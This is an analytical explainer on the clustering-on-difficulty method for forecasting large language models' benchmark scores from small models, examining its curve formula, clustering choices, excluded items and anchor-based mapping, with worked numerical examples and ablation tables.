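Because so many of the formula's assumptions are in doubt, the case for using it rests largely on how well it forecasts. Xu and colleagues tested this by removing $g$, $c$ or both from the formula and repeating the forecast for their 70-billion-parameter model on BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro, a test of professional and academic knowledge. The table gives the results from the earlier version of their paper. Each cell shows the forecast error on the predictable subset, then the error on the whole benchmark, both in percentage points.

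| Formula | BBH | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.29 / 1.77 | 1.14 / 1.28 | 1.27 / 1.35 |
| Without $c$ | 2.14 / 4.01 | 1.40 / 1.56 | 3.85 / 3.88 |
| Without $g$ | 10.27 / 11.20 | 4.04 / 3.55 | 4.40 / 4.37 |
| Without $g$ and $c$ | 8.90 / 8.88 | 3.81 / 3.35 | 4.30 / 4.27 |

In the version published at ICLR, the error for BBH as a whole is 0.47 points with the full formula, 4.10 without $c$ and 11.65 without $g$.

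The floor matters most on BBH. Many of its questions have a short list of possible answers, so small models score above zero by guessing, and a curve that starts at zero can't fit their scores. Removing $c$ forces every cluster's curve towards a perfect score, which Xu and colleagues consider unrealistic because training data are limited and some questions have ambiguous answers. Removing $c$ makes a clear difference on BBH and MMLU-Pro but a difference of only 0.28 points on MATH.

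Removing the guessing floor $g$ raises the error on the whole MATH benchmark from 1.28 to 3.55 points. This result is harder to explain, because MATH answers are free-form and a guess should almost never be right. The floor may be helping the curve fit slow early growth unrelated to guessing.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one formula is better than another. The error for BBH with the full formula fell from 1.77 to 0.47 points between the two versions of the paper, although the formula stayed the same, so other choices in the procedure can shift an error by more than a point. The comparison also uses only one target model, and a formula may do best on that model partly by luck. The errors on BBH without $g$ are much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

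### Four constants and eight models

The full formula has four constants, and Xu and colleagues fit them to only eight small models, with 122 million to 12 billion parameters. When most of those models still score near the floor on a cluster, even fewer of the measurements are informative.

Two curves can fit the small models' results about equally well and still give different forecasts for a large model. As an invented example, let $C = 1$ stand for the compute of the largest small model, and set $g = 0$. The first curve has $a = 1.5$, $b = 0.222$ and $c = 0$, which gives it a ceiling of 100%. The second has $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.325$ and $c = 0.6$, which gives it a ceiling of 55%. Both pass through 22% at $C = 1$ and 8% at a tenth of that compute, and they never differ by more than 0.6 points below $C = 1$. For a cluster of ten items with 100 sampled answers each, sampling error alone is about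 one point when accuracy is near 15%, so we could not tell from the small models which curve is right. But at 27 times the compute, roughly the gap between COD's 12-billion-parameter model and its 70-billion-parameter target, the first curve gives 49% and the second gives 40%.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this kind of instability even though their formula had only three constants and they had several checkpoints for each of eight model sizes. Their estimates stabilized only when the fit included models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's compute. COD's gap is a factor of 27, just within the lower limit. COD discards clusters whose fitted constants fall outside set limits, and averaging over many clusters can cancel some of the remaining errors, but not those that most clusters share, such as ceilings that are consistently too high.

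## How questions are sorted into clusters

COD's curve works best on groups of similar items, so a lot depends on how Xu and colleagues form the groups.

### Eight small models and a large target

The eight small models and the 70-billion-parameter target are all dense, meaning they use every parameter to process every token. They use Meta's Llama 3.1 architecture and were trained on the same in-house mixture of multilingual text, with extra weight on science, code and general knowledge. In the table below, training compute is the number of training tokens multiplied by the operations per token that Xu and colleagues list for each model.

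| Parameters | Training tokens (billions) | Training compute (FLOPs) | Target's compute is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 million | 26 | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 95,000 |
| 238 million | 45 | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 32,000 |
| 411 million | 72 | $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ | 12,000 |
| 652 million | 108 | $6.9 \times 10^{20}$ | 5,500 |
| 973 million | 153 | $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 2,700 |
| 1.9 billion | 277 | $4.6 \times 10^{21}$ | 840 |
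| 7 billion | 923 | $5.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 75 |
| 12 billion | 1,544 | $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 27 |
| 70 billion (target) | 8,012 | $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 1 |

The approximation $6ND$ for training compute leaves out attention, the operations that relate each token to earlier ones. Attention makes up a larger share of the compute in small models, so the approximation would make the gap between the 12-billion-parameter model and the target about 30-fold instead of 27-fold.

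At every size, the number of training tokens is about 17 times the number of operations per token. This constant ratio matters because COD's curve has compute as its only input. If some of the small models had trained on much more data for their size than others, two models with the same compute could have different scores, and no single curve would fit both.

The series is unevenly spaced. Five of the eight models have fewer than a billion parameters, and compute jumps 11-fold between the 1.9-billion and 7-billion models. Only the two largest are within a factor of 100 of the target, so the forecast depends heavily on them.

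Xu and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size on small models and extrapolated both settings to the larger ones. After a short warm-up, they kept the learning rate constant. The main experiment leaves out the final training phase that commercial developers usually include, in which a falling learning rate and higher-quality data can raise scores quickly.

The eight benchmarks contain 60,905 items in total:

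| Benchmark | Subject | Items |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,319 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 5,000 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 6,511 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 17,944 |
| MBPP | Short programming problems | 500 |
| AGIEval | Mixed exam questions | 8,063 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 9,536 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 12,032 |

Each prompt includes three to eight solved examples. The models have had no instruction tuning (the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), because even a small amount can change benchmark scores considerably.

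### Measuring the difficulty vectors

Xu and colleagues take 100 answers per item from each of three neighbouring checkpoints of every small model. They average the three pass rates for each model, and the eight averages form the item's difficulty vector.

The extra checkpoints reduce two kinds of noise. One is sampling error. If an item's true pass rate is 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 answers and 2.9 points with 300. These errors add up over eight models, so two items with true pass rates of 50% on every model would typically have measured vectors about 0.20 apart with 100 answers per model, and about 0.12 apart with 300. The difference is important because COD's clusters have a radius of at most 0.3.

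The other kind of noise comes from training, because a model's scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. When they averaged the final checkpoints of their small models, their forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 30 tasks. The relative error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval. This supports COD's averaging only indirectly, because they forecast the loss on correct answers, not accuracy. Averaging also can't remove noise that affects a whole training run, such as noise from the random starting values.

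Xu and colleagues estimate that sampling this many answers takes about 0.002% as much compute as training the 12-billion-parameter model. They assume that one run of a benchmark takes a million tokens, multiply by 100 runs, and count a token of inference (running the finished model) as a third of the compute of a training token.

That estimate is for a single small benchmark and counts 100 answers per item instead of 300. If each answer took 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, generating 300 answers to each of the 60,905 items with all eight models would take about 0.6% of the compute used to train them. The share of processor time could be higher, because generating text usually uses hardware less efficiently than training does, but it would still be small.

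Most of the compute for a forecast goes to training the small models. Xu and colleagues report 52,800 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model. If hours rise in proportion to compute, all eight small models took about 208,000 GPU-hours and the target about 4 million, so the forecast takes roughly 5% as much compute as the target. Most of that 5% goes to the 12-billion-parameter model. A developer that trains such a series anyway, for example to choose its data or settings, needs little extra compute for COD.

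The method needs some fairly capable small models. If a developer forecasting a model with about 10 billion parameters trained nothing larger than 2 billion, many items would have pass rates at or near zero in all the small models, and their vectors would give little indication of which ones are about to improve. Xu and colleagues call COD's accuracy unsatisfactory in this situation and say that fitting each item separately, as in PassUntil, tends to work better.

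### Forming the clusters

The distance between two vectors is the ordinary straight-line distance: take the difference in pass rate on each model, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Here are six invented items with pass rates on only four models:

| Item | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
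| C | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Items A, B and C improve early, and their vectors are within 0.24 of each other. Items D and E improve later, and their vectors are 0.07 apart. Item F has no clear trend. Its vector is 0.74 from A's, but both items have an average pass rate of 30%, so sorting by average difficulty would put them in the same group.

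COD clusters items with a modified version of MeanShift, an algorithm that finds places where many items lie close together. The forecaster doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance. MeanShift starts at one item, averages all the vectors within a set radius, moves to that average, and repeats until it stops moving. Items whose paths end at the same point form a cluster. With a radius of 0.3, the paths from A, B and C all end at the average of those three items. The paths from D and E end midway between them, and F stays where it is.

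K-means needs the number of clusters in advance. It places that many centres, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps. With two clusters, it groups F with D and E because it has to assign every item to a cluster. On their own, D and E have average pass rates of 0%, 0%, 7.5% and 32.5%, which looks like the start of a rising curve. With F included, the averages are 17%, 3%, 20% and 27%, which no longer rise steadily.

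DBSCAN, another standard algorithm, joins items in dense regions through chains of close neighbours and treats isolated items as outliers. With a linking distance of 0.4, it would leave out F but connect C to E, which are 0.36 apart. A, B, C, D and E would then form a single cluster, even though B and D are 0.66 apart. Such chains can put very different items in the same cluster.

Plain MeanShift can also produce clusters that are too wide, since a path may end far from the item where it began. Xu and colleagues therefore add limits on the width and size of clusters. Their procedure starts after they have set aside the items that no small model solves:

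1. **Choose a radius.** The radius $R$ is either 0.3 or a value estimated from how closely the items lie together, whichever is smaller.
2. **Run MeanShift** with that radius.
3. **Eject distant items.** Any item further than $R$ from the centre of its cluster becomes unassigned.
4. **Dissolve small clusters.** If a cluster has fewer than 10 items, all of them become unassigned.
5. **Repeat** with the unassigned items until the assignments stop changing. Items that still have no cluster are outliers, and COD fits no curve to them.

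With eight models, a radius of 0.3 allows an item to differ from the centre of its cluster by up to about 11 percentage points on every model, or by up to 30 points on one model if it matches the centre on the others. A cluster of the minimum size has ten items, each with 300 answers per model, so the standard error of a model's accuracy on the cluster's 3,000 answers is at most about 0.9 points.

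The minimum size, the maximum distance and a setting for estimating the radius are among the method's many adjustable settings. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that having so many could make COD harder to apply to new cases. They supply default values and suggest that forecasters can avoid the clustering settings by reusing existing cluster assignments. That would be safe only if the same items are easy and hard for a new developer's models.

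### Five algorithms compared

Xu and colleagues compared their algorithm with plain MeanShift, DBSCAN, K-means and an improved K-means. For the improved K-means, they searched for the number of clusters that brought the smallest cluster close to 10 items without going below it. They then removed items too far from their cluster's centre and dissolved any cluster that had become too small.

The table shows results from an earlier version of the paper, averaged over the eight benchmarks. Distance is the average distance within clusters, and errors are in percentage points.

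| Algorithm | Distance | Outliers | Mean error, predictable subset | Mean error, whole benchmark | Largest error, whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved MeanShift | 0.19 | 13.8% | 1.18 | 1.63 | 2.38 |
| MeanShift | 0.26 | 7.5% | 2.67 | 2.51 | 4.90 |
| Improved K-means | 0.15 | 13.2% | 2.35 | 2.82 | 5.56 |
| K-means | 0.40 | None | 3.03 | 3.06 | 8.99 |
| DBSCAN | 0.57 | 6.8% | 3.48 | 3.44 | 6.27 |

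In the version published at ICLR, Xu and colleagues report a mean error of 1.55 points for improved MeanShift. The means for plain MeanShift, improved K-means and K-means are still 2.51, 2.82 and 3.06, so they seem to have rerun only the winning method. Comparing the five results in the table is therefore fairer.

The ICLR version also misreports DBSCAN's mean and maximum errors. The errors it lists for individual benchmarks average about 3.4 points and reach 6.27 on AGIEval. With the corrected mean, DBSCAN ranks last on mean error.

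Improved MeanShift performed best because it avoided large errors. In the earlier version, it had the smallest error on only two of the eight benchmarks, AGIEval and DROP. K-means had an error of 0.00 on GSM8K, which must be partly luck, but its error on BBH was 8.99 points. Xu and colleagues aimed to minimize the worst error across benchmarks, and a developer who can't tell in advance which forecast will fail would probably want the same.

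Improved MeanShift has a lower average error than plain MeanShift, but nearly all of the difference comes from TriviaQA and DROP, where plain MeanShift missed by 4.90 and 4.00 points. On the other six benchmarks, the mean errors are 1.87 for improved MeanShift and 1.86 for plain MeanShift. Ejecting distant items may well prevent occasional large errors, but two benchmarks and one target model aren't much evidence.

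Tighter clusters did not always give better forecasts. The two algorithms with the loosest clusters, K-means and DBSCAN, had the largest mean errors. But improved K-means had the tightest clusters and about as many outliers as improved MeanShift, yet its mean error was more than a point higher than improved MeanShift's. It missed by over 4 points on GSM8K and over 5 on both AGIEval and DROP. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its search for the number of clusters, which works on some benchmarks but not others. Another possibility is that very tight clusters partly reflect noise in the pass rates.

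The share of outliers also varies by benchmark. Improved MeanShift left out 34% of the items in BBH and 22% in MBPP, but only 2.7% in MATH. Xu and colleagues found BBH questions with pass rates that go up and down as compute grows.

### Using the same readings twice

COD forms clusters from measured pass rates and then fits each cluster's curve to the same pass rates. This makes the fit vulnerable to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. A question can end up in a high-scoring cluster partly because chance in the sampling raised its pass rate, and the cluster's measured accuracy is then too high.

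Suppose that 1,000 items all have a true pass rate of 50% on the 12-billion-parameter model, and the forecaster samples 300 answers to each. If the forecaster splits the items into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half, the two halves will average about 52.3% and 47.7%. With fresh answers, both would average about 50%. A curve fitted to either half's original scores would start its extrapolation from a pass rate that is off by about 2.3 percentage points.

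Statisticians call this double dipping. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) illustrates it with 200 random draws from a single bell curve. A clustering algorithm can divide the draws into groups with clearly different averages, even though they all come from one population. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) clustered simulated data and calculated ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. When the data were pure noise, only 37% of the intervals contained the true difference, compared with 86% when there were moderate real differences and 91% when there were strong ones.

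COD's main divisions are probably fairly reliable, because pass rates range from 0% to 100% and sampling error is only a few points. An item that no model solves more than 5% of the time won't be grouped by chance with items that have pass rates of 80%. Items are more likely to be misplaced if they are near the border between two similar clusters or if their pass rates fluctuate a lot between checkpoints.

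Some of the bias also cancels out. In the example with 1,000 items, the overestimate in one half equals the underestimate in the other, so the overall average is still right. But COD then discards clusters whose curves rise too little. Because this keeps clusters that look steep partly by luck and may remove ones that look flat partly by bad luck, it could make the predictable subset appear to improve faster than it does.

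A simple check would be to cluster the questions using half of the sampled answers and fit the curves to the other half. Neufeld and colleagues review data thinning, a general form of this approach that splits each measurement into two independent parts. COD could do this without new samples, although each half would be noisier than the full set. Both halves would still share any fluctuation in the checkpoints they came from, so it would be better to also use different checkpoints for clustering and fitting.

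A similar bias affects the comparison of algorithms. The method with the lowest error out of five probably owes part of that result to chance, so its error on another target model is likely to be higher. But Xu and colleagues also had reasons for preferring MeanShift that don't depend on the results. It needs no preset number of clusters, and its radius limits how much the items in a cluster can differ.

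### Eight small models but nine dimensions

The reported forecast errors already include any bias from reusing the small models' measurements, because Xu and colleagues compare the forecasts with new measurements from the 70-billion-parameter target model. This test is fair only if the target's results played no part in forming the clusters. Xu and colleagues say that the difficulty vectors exclude the target, which leaves eight entries, one for each small model, but their appendix describes the vectors as nine-dimensional.

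The paper does not explain the ninth dimension. The maximum radius of 0.3 would fit nine entries, since two nine-entry vectors that differ by 0.1 in every entry are exactly 0.3 apart. With eight entries, the distance would be 0.283. The extra dimension could be a counting mistake or a small model that the paper doesn't list.

The more worrying possibility is that the ninth entry was the target, since the series has nine models when the target is included. COD would still have fitted its curves only to the small models, but the clusters would contain items already known to have similar pass rates on the target. Items with surprising results on the target would have been more likely to become outliers, so forecasts for the remaining items would look more accurate than they should. Nothing else in the paper suggests this happened, and the explicit statement that the target was excluded is evidence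 against it. Publishing the difficulty vectors would show whether the target was included.

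## What happens to the questions that cannot be predicted

COD extrapolates performance on only part of a benchmark, but a developer needs a score for all of it. The procedure removes the other questions at three stages, for different reasons, and the subset-to-full mapping then has to account for all of them at once.

### How items drop out

Xu and colleagues remove zero-performance items, those that all eight small models failed in all 300 sampled answers, before clustering. Large models may still succeed on these items, but a vector of zeros can't be used to predict when successes will begin. Keeping the items would also distort the clusters of hard items on which models have just started to improve. Suppose an item has a pass rate of 2% on the 7-billion-parameter model, 15% on the 12-billion-parameter model and zero on the rest. Its vector is 0.15 from a vector of zeros, well inside the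 clustering radius of 0.3. If ten such items shared a cluster with ten zero-performance items, the cluster's accuracy on the 12-billion-parameter model, the largest of the eight, would be 7.5% instead of 15%, and the fitted curve would be wrong for both groups.

Zero-performance items can have very different pass rates on the target model. If an item's true pass rate on the 12-billion-parameter model is 0.1%, there is a 74% chance that 300 samples contain no correct answer. The target model uses 27 times as much compute. If the item's answer loss falls as a power of compute, its pass rate on the target would be 8% with an exponent of 0.3 and 26% with an exponent of 0.5. For an item that starts at one in a million, the same exponents give 0.6% and 7%. COD would usually measure only zeros in all four cases.

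Whether an item counts as unsolved also depends on how many answers the evaluator samples. In a pilot test with four small open models, Hu and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per item on Emoji Movie and Date Understanding, and the models got most items right at least once. Some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, because both tasks have short answers.

Some of the outliers left over from clustering have erratic pass rates, as on BBH. Others are outliers because too few questions improve in the same way. A cluster needs at least ten questions, which is 2% of MBPP's 500 but 0.06% of TriviaQA's 17,944. On a small benchmark, a question with a smooth, usable trend may be left out because fewer than nine others share it. Benchmark size can't be the whole explanation, because about 12% of TriviaQA's questions and 20% of DROP's were outliers in the earlier version of the COD paper.

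The last group consists of items in clusters that COD rejects after fitting a curve. In some of these clusters, accuracy is still flat near the floor. In others, the fitted curve levels off too low, or the models had already solved nearly every item. A larger model will almost certainly solve the already solved items too, but COD has no separate forecast for them because they have no growth to fit. It discards them into the same pool as the items no model has solved.

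The earlier version of the paper gives enough figures to divide up three of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Predictable subset | Outliers | Other excluded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 52.5% | 33.6% | 14.0% |
| MATH | 81.2% | 2.7% | 16.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 94.4% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

The last column contains the rejected clusters and possibly the zero-performance items. Xu and colleagues describe zero-performance items as outliers too, so some or all of them may be in the middle column instead. The predictable subset in the version published at ICLR contains about 53% of BBH, 77% of MATH and 94% of MMLU-Pro.

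Xu and colleagues also compared the predictable subset with the full benchmark at each level of difficulty, using the 12-billion-parameter model's scores. Many of the questions excluded from MATH are hard ones with scores near zero, so accuracy on the subset should overstate accuracy on the full benchmark. The bias could be smaller on BBH, where the predictable share is about the same at every level.

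They suggest treating the predictable share as a measure of a benchmark's quality, and advise benchmark designers to screen out unpredictable clusters or add similar items to them. Adding items seems sensible, but screening out clusters could be a mistake, because the items that no small model can solve are often the ones that will distinguish between large models in the next generation.

### The rule for rejecting a fitted curve

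COD keeps a cluster only if its fitted constants satisfy

$$a > 1, \qquad b > 0.1, \qquad 0 \le c < 1$$

The limits on $a$ and $b$ are there to remove clusters with negligible growth, and the limit on $c$ removes clusters with a low ceiling.

At the limit of $b = 0.1$, a tenfold increase in compute cannot raise accuracy by more than 8.5 percentage points, even if the floor is 0% and the ceiling is 100%. Such a cluster could gain at most 12 points between the largest of the small models and the target.

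The limit on $c$ is loose. With no guessing floor, a value just below 1 gives a ceiling of about $e^{-1}$, or 37%. Ambiguous questions and gaps in the training data would have to affect most of a cluster to keep its ceiling that low. Such a curve is much more likely to come from fitting slow early growth as if it were a plateau.

With a stricter limit, whether a cluster stays in the forecast could depend on sampling noise. In the earlier example, two curves fit the small models' results almost equally well, one with $c = 0$ and the other with $c = 0.6$. Both pass COD's test, but only one would pass if the limit were 0.5.

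The meaning of the limit on $a$ depends on the unit of compute. When $C = 1$, the term $aC^{-b}$ equals $a$, so requiring $a > 1$ means that a model trained with one unit of compute must score less than 37% of the way from floor to ceiling. For example, a cluster might have $b = 0.3$ and $a = 3$ when the unit is $10^{20}$ FLOPs. The same curve has $a = 1.5$ when the unit is $10^{21}$ FLOPs and $a = 0.75$ when it is $10^{22}$, so the choice of unit alone could get the cluster rejected.

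Xu and colleagues define compute in FLOPs. If they also fitted the curves in single FLOPs, $a$ would be 3 million for this cluster. Among clusters that pass the limit on $b$, the limit on $a$ would then reject only the few on which the smallest model was already about 99% of the way to the ceiling. Anyone who reuses the threshold needs to use the same unit.

In Xu and colleagues' ablation (a test in which they remove or change one part of the method), removing all of these limits raises the mean forecast error over the eight benchmarks from 1.55 to 2.61 percentage points. The errors on MATH, MBPP and MMLU-Pro fall, so the errors on the other five must rise by at least 1.7 points on average. Another setting, which appears to require $c < 0.5$ (a ceiling above 61% when there is no guessing), has a mean error of 2.21 points.

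Removing the limits makes the mean error two thirds larger, so Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the forecasts are relatively insensitive to these settings seems too strong. The filtering probably helps, since it removes curves that are likely to extrapolate badly, but the evidence for these particular cut-offs again comes from one target model.

### From the subset to the whole benchmark

Let $s$ be the predictable subset's share of the items, $X$ a model's accuracy on that subset, and $Z$ its accuracy on the excluded items. Its accuracy $Y$ on the whole benchmark is then

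$$Y = sX + (1-s)Z$$

COD forecasts $X$ by extrapolating the clusters. It does not forecast $Z$ separately, but given $X$ and $s$, any forecast of $Y$ implies a forecast of $Z$. The subset-to-full mapping is therefore in effect a guess about how well the target will do on the excluded items.

This guess matters more when more questions are excluded. If the implied accuracy on the excluded questions is 10 percentage points too high, the forecast for the whole benchmark is 4.7 points too high on BBH, 2.3 on MATH and 0.6 on MMLU-Pro.

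Each small model provides one point for the mapping, made up of its accuracy on the subset and on the whole benchmark. In the version published at ICLR, Xu and colleagues fit these points with a monotone cubic smoothing spline, which is a smooth curve that never falls and is made of cubic pieces. The curve must pass through $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, but it can miss the models' points by a root-mean-square error of 0.005, or half a percentage point. This tolerance keeps the curve from following noise.

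As an invented example, suppose that 70% of a benchmark's items are in the predictable subset and that the forecaster has these scores:

| Model | Predictable subset | Excluded items | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of two small models | 20% | 0% | 14% |
| Larger of two small models | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| Anchor model | 90% | 30% | 72% |

Extrapolating the clusters gives a predicted score of 80% for the target model on the subset. This example joins the points with straight lines to keep the arithmetic simple, and a spline would give somewhat different numbers. If the forecaster has only the small models, the line runs from $(50\%, 35\%)$ to $(100\%, 100\%)$, and the forecast for the whole benchmark is 74%. This implies that the target solves 60% of the excluded items, although neither small model solved any. With the anchor model, the line runs from $(50\%, 35\%)$ to $(90\%,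 72\%)$, and the forecast falls to 63%, which implies that the target solves a little under a quarter of the excluded items.

The shape of the curve can also matter. The earlier version of the COD paper used a quartic (fourth-degree) polynomial and compared it with three alternatives. The table gives the forecast errors in percentage points.

| Mapping curve | BBH | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
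| Cubic polynomial | 3.38 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| Quartic polynomial | 1.77 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| Quintic polynomial | 0.18 | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| Cubic spline | 0.68 | 1.31 | 1.37 |

The choice of curve makes almost no difference on MMLU-Pro, where only 6% of items are outside the subset, but it changes the error by more than three points on BBH, where nearly half are. Xu and colleagues chose the quartic because it was the simplest curve that fitted adequately, though it didn't have the smallest errors. They judged that the cubic spline followed the points too closely. The smoothing spline that later replaced the quartic addresses this problem.

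### Why small models can't settle the mapping

Because the question types are usually the same inside and outside the subset, Xu and colleagues expect a model that scores higher on the subset to score higher on the whole benchmark too. Even if this is always true, it only shows that the curve relating the two scores rises, and many rising curves fit the same small models' scores.

Two versions of the benchmark in the example above could have the same predictable subset and differ only in their excluded items, none of which any small model solves. In one version, the excluded items are only slightly too hard for the small models, and the target solves 60% of them. In the other, they need much more compute, and the target solves 5%. If the target scores 80% on the subset, it scores 74% on the first version and 57.5% on the second. The small models' results are the same on every item, so any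 method that uses only those results has to make the same forecast for both versions, and that forecast must be wrong by at least 8 points on one of them.

Real small models usually solve some of the excluded items, particularly the outliers, so the mapping has some information about them. But the small models' points cover only the lower part of the curve. Above the largest small model, a forecaster without an anchor has to rely on the endpoint at $(1,1)$.

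The mapping's endpoints assume that a model scoring 0% or 100% on the subset has the same score on the whole benchmark. Xu and colleagues originally justified them with the converse, that a model scoring 0% or 100% on the whole benchmark must have the same score on the subset. The converse is true but does not establish the assumption. A model that solves everything in the subset may still fail many excluded items, and one that solves nothing in it may still solve some of the easy items that COD discarded. The error at the bottom rarely matters, because no developer wants to forecast a model with almost no ability, but the error at the top can matter a great deal. If, in the example, a model with a perfect score on the subset would solve only half of the excluded items, the correct endpoint would be $(100\%, 85\%)$, and the forecast without an anchor would fall from 74% to 65%.

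Some items will probably never be solved because they are faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and grading faults, such as a grader that accepts "4" but not "4.00". In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), Land and Bikel cite a GSM8K problem in which two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The correct total is 240, but the answer key lists 150. A model that answers correctly will be marked wrong, however much compute went into its training, and COD would probably record the question as a zero-performance item.

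If a question is ambiguous, its measured pass rate could even fall as models improve. Another GSM8K problem charges \$15 for the first paid hour of a carriage ride and "twice the cost" for each hour after that. The answer key assumes \$30 for every later hour, but most of the models in Land and Bikel's study, including all the frontier reasoning models, doubled the price each hour.

Many benchmarks contain such errors, but they are fairly rare in the ones that matter here. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports label errors in fifteen benchmarks, including GSM8K and DROP. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 randomly chosen GSM8K test problems. Land and Bikel's statistical method flagged under 1% of items in multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. The clearest cases from MATH were duplicate answer options, which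 can't occur in the free-form test that COD uses.

If bad answer keys make 2% of questions unsolvable, the endpoint should be $(100\%, 98\%)$, which lowers the 74% forecast in the example by only 1.2 points. This is a much smaller problem for the mapping than valid questions that stay too hard for the target model.

A forecaster could look beyond the small models' ordinary scores for information about these questions. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) tests a method that finetunes small models on a task (trains them further on examples of it) and uses the results to predict the loss at which larger models will start to beat chance without finetuning. In the tests, the 3-billion-parameter models were still at chance, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models rose above it by the end of training. A prediction counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss.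 The method could help with benchmarks on which many items are still at zero, but it forecasts only when a whole task begins to improve, and the mapping also requires knowing how many of the excluded items the target will solve.

### What an existing large model adds

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) separately tested 11 methods of estimating a model's full benchmark score from a subset of items, using 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models on each. One method scores a model on 50 randomly chosen items and estimates its full score with a regression fitted to other models' results. Its mean error was 2.9 percentage points when the models were split at random into known models and targets, but 13.6 points when the regression was fitted to the weaker half of the models and applied to the top 30%. For those strong models, using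 the average on the 50 items as the estimate gave an error of 4.6 points.

Even with 200 items, the regression's error for the stronger models was 11.1 points, while the simple average's error fell to 2.0. COD's mapping should have smaller errors than this regression because it uses between half and nearly all of the items on the benchmarks with published shares, it has a single input, and its small models follow the same recipe as the target. But COD also has to apply a relation learned from weak models to a much stronger one, and Zhang and colleagues found that most methods failed at this.

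An anchor model reduces this problem because it provides a point near or beyond the target's expected score. Xu and colleagues used Qwen2-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about as many parameters as the target. Evaluators can run it on the whole benchmark, so both its subset accuracy and its full score are known before the target exists. (Its scores could also serve as a naive forecast by themselves.)

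Adding this one point reduced COD's mean error from 2.65 to 1.55 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from MATH, where the error fell from 3.99 to 0.79 points, and AGIEval, where it fell from 4.98 to 1.64. The error rose from 1.59 to 2.42 points on MBPP and from 1.32 to 1.39 on MMLU-Pro, although Xu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

The earlier version of the paper includes a second anchor, an in-house ByteDance model. ByteDance trained it on the same data as the target but gave it a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. The mean error in that version was 3.96 points without an anchor, 1.59 with Qwen2-72B and 1.63 with the in-house model. The similar means from two such different anchors are encouraging.

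The effects on individual benchmarks were less stable. On MBPP, anchoring on Qwen2-72B reduced the error from 8.80 to 2.56 points in the earlier version but increased it in the later one. The later version used a new mapping curve and was already accurate on MBPP without an anchor.

Xu and colleagues take these results as evidence that different model families share the same mapping. They fitted the curve to the small models alone, then checked whether the anchors were compatible with it. They conclude that the clusters reflect properties of the benchmark itself, which would make it safe for other developers to reuse them.

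This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Two families can have the same total scores on the subset and the full benchmark while solving different items, so agreement on the mapping doesn't show that they agree on which items are easy or predictable. Zhang and colleagues also found that most methods for estimating full scores were less accurate the more the target's pattern of right and wrong answers differed from those of the known models. An anchor could be especially misleading if its training data included the test questions or very similar ones. It might solve excluded items that the target can't, and the mapping would then overestimate the target's full score.

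Xu and colleagues gave the same anchor to two methods that fit a single curve of accuracy against compute. One fits COD's exponential formula to the whole benchmark. The other uses a broken neural scaling law, which joins several power laws into one smooth curve. The table shows mean errors over the eight benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Method | Without anchor | With anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Single exponential curve | 3.10 | 3.08 |
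| Broken neural scaling law | 5.17 | 3.60 |
| COD | 2.65 | 1.55 |

The broken scaling law's mean error fell by more points than COD's, although by a smaller proportion, so Xu and colleagues are wrong to say that neither single-curve method benefited. Nearly all of that gain came from BBH, where the error dropped from 13.05 to 1.28 points. On AGIEval, the error rose from 0.82 to 6.65. Their claim is roughly right for the exponential curve, which improved on GSM8K and DROP but got worse on the other six benchmarks.

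The paper's explanation for the difference is still plausible. A single-curve method has to place Qwen2-72B on a plot of accuracy against compute. But Alibaba used different training data, so a ByteDance model with the same compute might score much higher or lower, and the anchor can then make the fitted curve less accurate. COD's mapping relates one score to another and doesn't use the anchor's compute. If better training data raise accuracy on the subset and on the excluded items together, the anchor moves further along the same curve. If the data help mainly with the excluded items, the anchor moves off the curve and COD has the same problem as the other methods.

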